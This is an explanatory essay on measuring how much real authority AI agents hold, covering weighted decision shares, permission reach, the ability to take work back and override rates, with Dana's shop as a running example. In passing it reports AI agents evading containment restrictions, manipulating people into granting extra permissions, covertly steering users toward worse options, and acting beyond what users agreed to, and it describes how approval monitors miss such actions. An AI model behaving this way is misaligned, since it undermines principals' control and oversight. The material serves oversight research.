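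Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, covers a model for sorting recalculations of unemployment benefits by whether the payment was likely to rise, fall or stay the same. The department wanted the model so that it could close recalculations with no expected change. The system scored 30 points, which made it Level I. It got one point because its impacts were reversible and one because they would be brief. It got four for using data from several sources and another four for connecting to other IT systems. By my addition, the form's data questions accounted for 18 of the 30 points.

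That makes sense for deciding which safeguards a system needs, since messy data can cause errors. It makes less sense as a weight for authority, because a decision is just as grave when the AI makes it from a single clean database.

The level also applies to a whole system rather than a single decision. The department receives roughly 300,000 of these recalculations a year, but none of the scored questions covered volume. The worst case given on the form is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. The loss could be minor for one claimant but add up to a large sum across all of them.

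The scoring also handles uncertainty badly. The current instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so the less a department knows about a decision's consequences, the less serious the decision looks.

Finally, the levels work better as categories than as weights, because they are ordinal and don't establish how many Level I decisions equal one at Level IV.

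### Weights from what people would pay to keep a decision

Economists have also tried to measure what a decision right is worth to the person who holds it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that paired participants as principal and agent. Whoever controlled a project chose which version of it to carry out and how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over control. At that level, she should have found keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

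Keeping control and handing it over each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The experimenters later offered the principals the same gambles with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth to them. If the principals had cared only about the payoffs, they should have valued the two gambles equally. On average, they valued the gamble from handing over control roughly a sixth more, so they had been demanding extra money to give up the decision, beyond what it could earn them.

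This supports the idea that control matters for its own sake, at least for people, but it doesn't help much with weights. If Dana adds a sixth to the weight of every decision, the numerator and denominator rise in proportion and the AI's share stays at 13.3%. The premium matters only if it differs between decisions. It probably does, since she may care a lot about choosing her products and not at all about approving refunds. We'd then need a separate premium for each kind of decision, and people who have never been offered such a trade may not have a stable figure in mind.

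Prices like these could also fall as people get used to delegating. If Dana stops caring about stock orders after a year of letting the AI place them, she would accept less money to give them up. A share weighted by her prices would then fall even though the AI was placing as many orders as before, which is a flaw in a measure meant to detect gradual loss of control.

### Values that resist a common scale

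All the weights so far depend on measuring every stake on a single scale. Farzulla doubts that this is always possible, because stakes can be multidimensional, incomparable or uncertain, and people may misreport them for strategic reasons. Farzulla suggests reporting stakes separately when they don't share a scale. Farzulla also argues that a right that must not be traded off should limit which decisions are allowed before any stakes are added up. Otherwise, enough small benefits could outweigh a violation of that right.

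People compare trivial and grave decisions all the time, but their choices show only which matters more to them, not by how much. If Dana has one free hour to check either refunds or whether the AI's replies leak customers' addresses, her choice shows which she thinks matters more. But she can know that a leaked address is worse than a mistaken refund without knowing whether it is ten or a thousand times worse, and the weighted share depends on that multiple.

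Even when all stakes are measured in euros, an average can hide a rare grave decision. The replies' two-euro average could come from 900 replies worth two euros each, or from 899 worth one euro and one worth 901, perhaps because it offered a discount to a wholesale buyer. The AI's share is 13.3% either way. A grave decision also becomes harder to see as a business grows. If a retailer's decisions involve 10 million euros a month, letting the AI decide a 40,000-euro contract adds only 0.4 percentage points to its share. Farzulla recommends publishing the spread of stakes and the worst cases alongside any total.

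### Ranges, separate tallies and a list

Uncertain weights can be expressed as ranges. Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each quantity and running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. Dana has only two uncertain weights, so she can work out the extremes directly. Suppose a reply is worth between 1 and 20 euros and a contract between 20,000 and 40,000, depending on how soon she could leave it.

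| Who decided the unread contract | Lowest AI share | Highest AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| The AI | 51.4% | 62.5% |

The ranges are wide, but they don't overlap. Within these limits, whether the AI holds more than half of the shop's weighted decisions depends on who really decided one contract, not on the weight given to a reply. Farzulla proposes this sort of check for decisions about consent, in which one relies on an answer that holds for every plausible set of weights and reports any other answer as dependent on the weights.

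Keeping a separate tally for each kind of decision avoids having to weight one kind against another. The AI settled 100% of replies, 75% of refunds, 50% of stock orders and none of the contracts, or one of the two if we count the unread one. Four figures are less convenient than one, but they would immediately show if the AI started signing contracts, which a single total might not. Canada's levels could serve as the classes where a decision affects people's rights. The classes still have to be narrow enough that their decisions are alike, or the 901-euro reply will be hidden again.

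The simplest safeguard is a list of the largest decisions, with a note of who settled each. Dana's top 20 would be the two contracts and the 18 stock orders, which together account for 94% of the money at stake. The AI settled nine of the 20, or ten if we count the unread contract as its decision. The list requires only a ranking, so Dana doesn't have to decide whether a contract is worth 40 orders or 400, and she could read all 20 entries in an evening. But she can list only the decisions she recognises as large, and the reply that promised a discount to a wholesaler would have looked like any other reply.

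## How much is the AI allowed to do, beyond what it has done?

Dana's AI can make payments from an account that holds 60,000 euros. Last month it paid out 12,000 euros, 3,000 in refunds and 9,000 for stock. The share of decisions the AI makes, weighted or not, reflects only the payments it made, although Dana also gave it the power to pay out the other 48,000 euros.

The AI's reach in payments was the whole 60,000 euros, ignoring any money that came in during the month, and it used a fifth of that:

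use of reach = amount the AI paid out ÷ amount it could have paid out = 12,000 ÷ 60,000 = 20%

Suppose Dana now sets two caps, 1,000 euros per payment and 15,000 euros a month. None of last month's payments was over 1,000 euros, so all of them would still have gone through. The count share stays at 96.9% and the stakes-weighted share at 13.3%. But the AI's reach falls by three quarters, to 15,000 euros, and its use of that reach rises from 20% to 80%.

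Only the monthly cap limits the total the AI can pay out in a month. With just the cap on single payments, the AI could still empty the account in 60 payments of 1,000 euros. If the monthly cap resets on the first of the month, the AI could pay out 15,000 euros on 31 March and another 15,000 the next day.

An AI's reach, meaning everything it is allowed to do, matters because its past behaviour is a good guide only while conditions stay the same. If the vendor replaced the model, or a fraudulent email tricked the AI into paying a false invoice, the possible loss would depend on what the AI could do, not on what it usually did. But reach is a poor measure on its own, because an idle agent with wide access would rank above one with narrower access that runs a shop all day.

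### The dimensions of a permission

Money is only one limit on what an AI may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the tools an agent has from the extent to which it acts without its user. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools can keep asking for feedback. Reach depends on both, so it should include only what the AI can do without approval. If Dana had to approve every stock order, permission to propose orders would add nothing to the AI's reach on paper, but it would in practice if she approved them all without reading them.

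A permission can be wide or narrow in at least five ways.

| Dimension | Narrow grant | Wide grant |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Issue refunds | Run any command on the shop's computer |
| Amount | 1,000 euros per payment, 15,000 a month | The whole account |
| Duration | One hour, for one task | Until Dana remembers to cancel it |
| Whose data | The customer who wrote in | All customers, and Dana's private email |
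| Passing it on | The AI must act itself | The AI can give the permission to other agents |

**Duration** is easy to forget, because an unused permission takes no effort to leave in place. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes measuring "authority-time", the extra authority an agent holds during a task, added up over the time the agent holds it. For the shop, 60,000 euros of spending power held for 30 days comes to 1.8 million euro-days. If the AI received the exact amount for each payment one hour beforehand, the same 12,000 euros of payments would need only 500 euro-days. This is feasible for some kinds of access. For example, programs that connect to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can already get passes that expire after an hour and work only for named projects.

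**Access to data** is harder to express as an amount. In a user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people gave agents more access than necessary, a problem also seen with older software, and became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. The researchers then built a model to predict what each person would allow. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, and 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. Software like this could spare people many tedious questions. But if it granted permissions by itself, the person would also have delegated the decision about what the agent can access, and a measure of reach would have to include whatever the software might approve.

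**The power to pass permissions on** can undo the other limits. If Dana's 15,000-euro cap applies to each agent separately, and her AI can start four more agents with the same permissions, those four alone could empty the account.

You can sometimes compare two sets of permissions without putting a number on either. Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that a principal has authorised in advance a "delegation envelope". In their example, a travel agent may rebook a trip by itself only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200 dollars. If a principal makes some conditions stricter and loosens none, the new envelope lies inside the old one, so reach can't have grown. Dana's caps pass this test. But if she adds the caps and also lets the AI set prices, each envelope contains actions that the other lacks. To say which is larger, she has to weigh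 spending against pricing, which has the same problems as any other weighting.

### Why the reach of two permissions isn't the sum

Suppose the AI has one permission to pay approved suppliers up to 15,000 euros a month and another to add suppliers to the approved list. Dana wants to know the most she could lose for good.

| Permissions held | Largest unrecoverable loss (euros) |
|---|---|
| Pay approved suppliers | 4,500 |
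| Add suppliers to the list | 0 |
| Both | 15,000 |

With only the first permission, the AI could at worst order 15,000 euros' worth of useless stock from real suppliers, who would take it back at a 30% loss, or 4,500 euros. With only the second, it could add a name to the list of approved suppliers, which moves no money. With both, it could approve a supplier that doesn't exist and send it the full 15,000 euros, more than three times the two separate losses combined.

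The combined reach of two permissions can also be smaller than the sum of their separate reaches. If the AI can pay refunds and stock orders from the same account of 60,000 euros, it can spend up to 60,000 euros with either permission alone or with both.

Reach depends on the whole set of permissions, so adding up the reach of each one can give an answer that is too high or too low. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 permissions have 190 pairs and over a million possible subsets. A principal can instead start from the losses she fears most and ask which permissions would together allow each one. Rules against both drafting and approving the same payment work this way.

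Splitting the permissions between two AI agents helps only if the agents don't cooperate. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore measure the resources available to agents "alone or in groups able to coordinate". If Dana used one agent to manage the supplier list and another to pay invoices, each agent's permissions would look harmless, but a fraudster who deceived both could still take the 15,000 euros.

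### How political scientists score delegated power

Researchers who study how legislatures delegate to governments, and governments to international organisations, have had to score powers from documents, whether or not anyone has used those powers.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran built a well-known index for *Delegating Powers* (1999), their study of major US laws since the Second World War:

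discretion = delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio)

The delegation ratio is the share of a law's major provisions that give authority to the executive. The constraint ratio is the number of kinds of constraint in the law divided by 14, the number of kinds on the index's list, which includes spending limits, reporting duties and the need for another body's approval. In a test of the theory that Congress delegates less when the president belongs to the opposing party, the index scores fitted the theory. That is some evidence that the index tracks real discretion, though it can't show that the scores are the right size.

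Dana's AI may settle three of the shop's four kinds of decision, so its delegation ratio is 0.75. Without constraints, its discretion would also be 0.75. Her two caps are both spending limits, so they count as one kind of constraint out of 14, and discretion falls to 0.70. That is a 7% drop in the index, while the AI's reach in euros drops by 75%. The drops differ because Epstein and O'Halloran don't compare the importance of the constraints, as Brown (2009) notes in *Measuring Delegation*. A token reporting duty would lower the score just as much as the caps.

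Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, doubts that the constraint ratio is a valid measure of how tightly legislators meant to bind whoever carries out a law. Later researchers have separated constraints on a whole law from those tied to a particular power. The same distinction would help Dana, because a monthly cap on the account limits everything the AI buys, while a cap on refunds doesn't limit stock orders. Bolton and Thrower add that the index covers only a small subset of legislation. That problem may be easing. *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* describes software that accurately reproduced hand-coded scores for European Union laws and covered all directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. Software permissions should be easier to score than laws because they follow a fixed format.

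Brown tackles international organisations with ten indicators in three groups: the services an organisation provides, its autonomy and its resources. The total runs from 0 to 48, although the ranges given for the ten indicators add up to only 45. Resources are there because a formal power means little without the staff and money to use it. Several of the rules would carry over to AI:

- An organisation gets one point if a member state can trigger a special investigation, two if the organisation itself can, and three if an outsider can. An AI that acts on incoming emails similarly lets strangers set it in motion.
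- Management autonomy is higher when more members have to agree before they can change what the organisation does. In a company, one could ask how many people must agree before anyone can withdraw an AI's permission.

Brown tested the index on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and on the International Monetary Fund. The scores changed when historians would expect them to. For example, the IAEA's monitoring score rose from 1 to 3 in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new powers to inspect. Researchers call this kind of match with informed opinion face validity. This match doesn't show that one point for monitoring equals one point for enforcement, and Brown accepts that the weights are debatable.

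The most extensive effort of this kind is probably the Regional Authority Index, by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues. It scores regional governments year by year on ten dimensions, five for what a region decides within its own territory and five for its say in national decisions. In tests, an early version broadly agreed with older measures of decentralisation. This is reassuring, but if all the measures score formal rules, they could all miss the same informal shift in power. The same split between dimensions would be useful for AI. An agent that settles refunds has authority over one area, whereas one that drafts the shop's yearly plan has a say in everything, even if Dana signs the plan.

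### Scoring the scope of AI agents

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include permission lists among 14 proposed metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. For each type of action, such as changing a live product's code or starting a training run, a company would record how much human approval an AI needs and any important exceptions. They think this is fairly practical because companies already have to make these choices when they deploy agents, and would only have to write them down.

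They also point out the list's weaknesses. Managers may grant exceptions easily or approve actions without much thought, so the list can differ from what happens. Dana's list would show that contracts need her signature, but not that she signed one without reading it. The entries also have to be specific enough to be meaningful but general enough to compare between companies. And the list doesn't reflect how reliable the AI is, although a reliable AI may need less oversight for the same action.

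A different approach is to read the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact, namely what actions the agent can take and how well its environment contains it. The other three concern oversight, and cover whether there are limits on the exchanges between agents, whether the system has to consult a human, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing. The grades rest largely on particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

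Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade for actions, usually because they could run any code they wrote. Seven got the highest grade for acting without a human. The researchers graded the applications without running the agents, which avoids the expense and risk of doing so. They also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how much authority agents have.

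Overall agreement among the three graders was fairly good, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on actions, the attribute closest to reach, was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools, which the standard settings don't reveal. Settings can also be misleading, because a system may consult a human at one point while several other agents inside it consult no one. AutoGen has a feature that can let a system create an unlimited number of further agents. Inspecting the code also can't show what an agent's owner later connects it to. The same program would get the same score in two shops, even if one owner linked it to an empty test account and the other to her savings.

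In AI companies, the computing power that Pistillo and colleagues would track plays much the same role as money in the shop. The more of it an agent can use without asking, the more experiments it can run and the larger they can be. One could also add it up across agents and follow it over time. But it's a rough guide, since a small experiment that weakens a safety test could matter more than a huge one that makes a model slightly faster.

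Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions they will always reserve for humans, such as whether to release a model. This is the reverse of a permission list and is probably easier to keep complete, because it is short. They say it is still unclear which decisions companies will commit to reserving. They also want companies to describe every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway. This is sensible, because they report that agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. The permissions of such an agent show only the minimum it can do.

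### Permissions granted and permissions needed

Under the old computer security rule of least privilege, a program or person should have only the permissions that the task requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends this for every permission an AI holds, and warns that a highly capable AI might manipulate poorly informed people into granting it more. The gap between what an agent holds and what it needs is a useful measure of how much reach a principal could take away without stopping the agent from doing its task. For Dana's payments last month, the gap was 48,000 of 60,000 euros.

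Studies suggest that such excess is common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new job. It found thousands of skills (about 6,590, calculated from the reported shares) that take actions beyond what the job requires. General tools made up 33.55% of these (2,211) and productivity tools 24.40% (1,608). These shares don't show that general tools are especially risky, because there may be more of them. The excess came mainly from the plain-language instructions rather than the code, so a reviewer who checked only the code would miss most of it.

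Agents can also choose tools with more power than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes FORTIS, a test that measures how often agents do this when tools come in five levels of power. The paper also mentions earlier schemes that charged human users a higher price for riskier access. Prices like these could serve as weights for reach, but someone would have to set them.

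*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies gave employees permissions by job title, and tolerated the excess, because nobody could reissue them for every task. An AI's task arrives as text, and the study concludes that software can feasibly use that text to work out which permissions the AI needs at that moment. It also argues that an agent, however clever, can't misuse a password it never received, though a capable agent might find another way in.

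Limits that fit well today can loosen over time. Owners have to update what counts as normal access, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much. If Dana raises the monthly cap by 10% every month because the shop is growing, the cap goes from 15,000 to about 47,000 euros in a year. No single increase would worry her, so she would notice only if she compared the current cap with the original one or with what the AI spends.

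### Can the principal take the work back?

Dana can click once to cancel the AI's permission to answer customers. She would then have to answer about 30 customers a day herself, which at six minutes each would take three hours a day, or 90 hours a month. If she doesn't have those hours, she will probably switch the AI back on, so her right to cancel gives her less control than it seems to.

Brown writes that delegation is never permanent, only easier or harder to retract. The index partly accounts for this by deducting points when a treaty lets states leave, opt out or suspend their duties. But these are only legal ways out, and a state that is free to leave an inspection agency might still have no inspectors of its own.

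Lack of time and loss of skill can both make it harder for people to check AI's work. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors, and that companies may employ fewer researchers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic examine about 50 records of AI activity a week. At that rate, a sudden backlog of 5,000 alerts would take about 100 weeks to clear. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, but nobody outside it knows by how much.

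A principal could test her capacity to resume the work in the same way that companies test their backups, by actually using it. The result would be a share:

resumable share = decisions she could settle in time and well enough without the AI ÷ decisions the AI settles now

If Dana has 30 spare hours a month, she could write 300 of the 900 replies herself, so her resumable share for replies is a third. She could also decide that some messages never needed an answer, because giving up a task is another way to take back authority if she can live without the result.

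Stock orders need a different test. Writing nine orders takes only an afternoon, but Dana may no longer know which products sell. She could write her own orders before looking at the AI's, and later compare how much of each selection would have sold. This takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the business. To test the whole ordering process, including whether she still has the suppliers' phone numbers, she would have to suspend the AI for a week.

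If Dana knows the date of a drill in advance, she can prepare, and the result will look better than it would in a real emergency. Repeated drills are worth doing because they keep her in practice, but that practice also makes her score a poor guide to how owners who never run drills would do. And a week without the AI in a quiet March would be weak evidence of how she would manage in December, when there may be three times as many orders.

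## What does it show when the principal rarely overrides the AI?

Last month Dana reversed 2 of her AI's 969 decisions, an override rate of 0.2%. She examined only 40 of those decisions and could hardly have reversed one she never saw, so the low rate doesn't show that the AI nearly always does what she would have done.

The 0.2% is the product of two other rates:

override rate over all decisions = review rate × override rate among reviewed decisions

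Dana reviewed 40 of 969 decisions (4.1%) and reversed 2, so her override rate was 5% of the decisions she reviewed and 0.2% of all decisions. Both rates are correct, but each has to be quoted with its base. The 5% is the better guide to how often Dana disagrees with the AI, because the 0.2% falls whenever she reviews less. If she reviewed only 20 of 969 decisions next month and reversed one, her override rate would still be 5% of the decisions she reviewed, but it would halve to 0.1% of all decisions.

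### What the unread decisions might contain

If the 40 decisions were a random sample, Dana would probably have reversed about 5% of the other 929 too, or about 46. But 40 is a small sample. The usual 95% interval around 2 out of 40 runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 153.

The sample probably wasn't random either. If Dana opened the decisions that looked odd, the unread ones are probably better than 5% suggests. If she read whatever the AI chose to show her, they could be worse. She could fix this by having software pick decisions at random, but she would have to read around 460 of them to know the rate to within about two percentage points.

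A random sample would also be a poor way to check the stock orders, because the AI placed only nine and a random sample of 40 would include none of them about two times in three. It would make more sense for Dana to read all nine orders and sample the replies.

We should expect low review rates when AI produces so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents write. So a low override rate across all decisions may mostly reflect how much there is to read.

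### Keeping every right and deciding little

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and the principal isn't. If the principal becomes informed about a matter with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. When neither is informed, nothing happens.

If the principal looks into 10% of matters properly (E = 0.1) and the subordinate is informed about 90% (e = 0.9), the subordinate has real authority in 81% of matters, although the principal keeps every formal right. If the subordinate were always informed, that share would be 90%. The real authority of an AI that is good at its job is therefore close to 1 − E, the share of matters that the principal hasn't looked into properly.

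A human subordinate may show less initiative if his boss keeps checking on him, but checking presumably doesn't have this effect on an AI agent. For Dana, then, the main drawback of checking is the time it takes her.

We can't tell from the override rate how much real authority the AI has. Suppose two shop owners use equally good AIs, both with e = 0.9. One owner is hurried and the other careful, and they also differ in how often they would want something other than the AI's choice if they were informed.

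| | Hurried owner | Careful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is informed (E) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| How often she would want something else | 18% | 2% |
| Override rate over all matters | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| AI's real authority | 81% | 9% |

The rate at which a principal overrides the AI is E × e × the chance that she wants something other than what it proposes, where E is the chance that she learns which option is best for her and e is the chance that the AI learns which is best by its own criteria. A hurried owner may therefore rarely override her AI even if it serves her much worse than the AI of an owner with more time, because she rarely finds out.

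A low rate can come from at least four things, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What the principal does | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Examines the proposals and likes them | Answers she writes before seeing the AI's usually match |
| Trust | Looks less often because past checks went well | Her review rate falls, and spot checks still find few mistakes |
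| Inattention | Opens the proposals but doesn't read them | She approves faster than anyone could read |
| Options already chosen by the AI | Reads carefully, but only what the AI put forward | She often prefers an option that the AI left out, once somebody shows it to her |

A low override rate can have more than one explanation at once. The principal may trust the AI, which is reasonable if its record justifies it, but a principal who trusts the AI gradually stops making the checks that would show whether that trust is still justified.

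### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem with Cursor, a rival coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

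People who read every request and work with a good agent might also accept 93% of requests, so the figure doesn't prove that users are tired or careless. It also covers only the actions that the tool asked about, not those that users had already allowed. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second AI model can take the user's place by judging the riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls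 auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests, and arguably a step back for people who read each one carefully.

Auto mode makes the user's override rate even harder to interpret, because a machine does the refusing and the user refuses far fewer actions. At Cursor, a similar model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and explains why to the agent, which can often find a safer route without involving the user. These refusals limit the agent but don't show that the principal is exercising judgement, so it seems best to count them separately from the user's own overrides.

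Anthropic also offers a "plan mode", in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before the agent starts. One approval may then cover dozens of actions, so the number of overrides will drop. But the user may have more say than before, because changing a plan affects everything that follows.

### An AI whose opinions came from a coin flip

When a person agrees with an AI, it is usually impossible to tell what the person would have chosen alone. In an experiment at Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by choosing the AI's opinions at random (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory service raised productivity on a fictional cooperative's farms, and then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

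Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions the analysts had to make along the way:

- whether to measure harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to study all member farms or only those that had enrolled;
- whether to count each farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

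Both options were defensible in every decision. For each analyst and decision, one coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and another determined its final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was also supposed to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option.

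On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time by chance, so 86% agreement doesn't mean that the agent settled 86% of the decisions. If analysts simply followed the agent on a share d of decisions and made the rest independently, agreement would be d + (1 − d) ÷ 2, which equals 86% when d is 72%. The researchers also estimated the effect at 72 percentage points, measured as the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

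According to KIberblick, 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them switched. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could have been chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's advice on the final question after the agent had already shaped the evidence for it.

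The experiment had no randomly assigned group without AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI and served as a reference group. Another Chinese outlet, IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the reference group was small and its members chose to be in it, the gap may partly reflect who they were. Still, following the agent may have been quite sensible.

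Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, any systematic difference between the two groups of analysts' choices can be attributed to the agent's influence. The coin flip doesn't reveal why analysts followed the agent. They may have found its arguments convincing, or they may have just gone along. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Their written explanations rarely help show which, because 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

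The effect may be weaker elsewhere, because the researchers told the agent to take sides, they used only one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But an agent that wasn't told to favour anything still picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many analysts followed such an agent, they would tend to reach the same conclusion, which would look like agreement among independent experts.

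IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Experts did better in a small study where answers could be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task up and scrutinised the agent's output. Perhaps expertise mainly helps people find mistakes, so it doesn't help them much when they choose between two defensible options.

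People also follow bad advice. Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday choices such as buying a fitness tracker. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers moved preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions, and that most participants still called them helpful.

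### When a court treats advice as the decision

European courts have had to settle who makes the decision when a person signs off on a machine's advice. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and it entitles the person to an explanation. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions, because it only supplied the scores and the lenders decided.

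In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

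This test concerns real authority. A bank employee may have every right to ignore the score, but that matters little if employees hardly ever do. How often they approve people with poor scores is obvious evidence, although the Court set no threshold. Like any override rate, it is ambiguous, because a careful employee would also rarely depart from a reliable score. A court would still need to ask whether she considered anything else.

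### High override rates are ambiguous too

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, such as when the patient is allergic to the drug. Most of this software follows fixed rules and isn't AI in the modern sense, but the doctor's position is similar to Dana's. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

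A high override rate might suggest that doctors are in charge and using their own judgement, but it doesn't show that their judgement is good. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers assessed a sample of these overrides and judged only about half of them appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function.

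Alert fatigue in hospitals produces many overrides, while approval fatigue in coding tools produces few, probably because tired people choose whichever response takes less effort. A tired doctor dismisses the alert to carry on prescribing, and a tired programmer clicks "approve" to carry on programming. Inattention therefore raises or lowers the override rate, depending on which response the software makes easier.

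Overrides can also increase because people are doing their job well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines software development at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Human reviewers were evidently still changing a good deal of the code. The drawback was that the extra code didn't fully turn into extra software.

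Good reviewing has an awkward side effect, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. If an AI gets a share r of its work right and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, then the share of finished work that is right is:

r + (1 − r) × c

In Azevedo's example, the AI gets about 67% of the work right on its own and a person corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Someone who judges the AI by the finished work will overestimate its accuracy by about a third, and may give it more authority because of corrections that a person made. A record of overrides helps the principal separate the AI's own performance from the corrected result. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulations.

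The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much a principal should review. Suppose Dana's AI gets 95% of its decisions right, she catches 80% of the errors in what she reads, and she wants 97% of decisions to end up right. She needs to remove two percentage points of error, and reading everything would remove four, so she would have to read half the decisions, about 485 a month, rather than 40.

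### Telling good proposals from bad ones

Neither a low nor a high override rate is good in itself, so we need to know which proposals the principal rejects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of using AI advice badly. A person can follow it too often or too rarely, or about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions. To measure these errors, the paper compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with those of one who must also follow the AI exactly as often as she does.

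Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and a perfect reader could tell the good ones from the bad. Approving a bad proposal costs 50 euros, and rejecting a good one costs 10 euros in delays.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Bad ones among them | Total loss (euros) | Loss from rejecting too few | Loss from rejecting the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | 540 | 0 | 540 |
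| Cleo | 4 | 4 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 420 | 300 | 120 |

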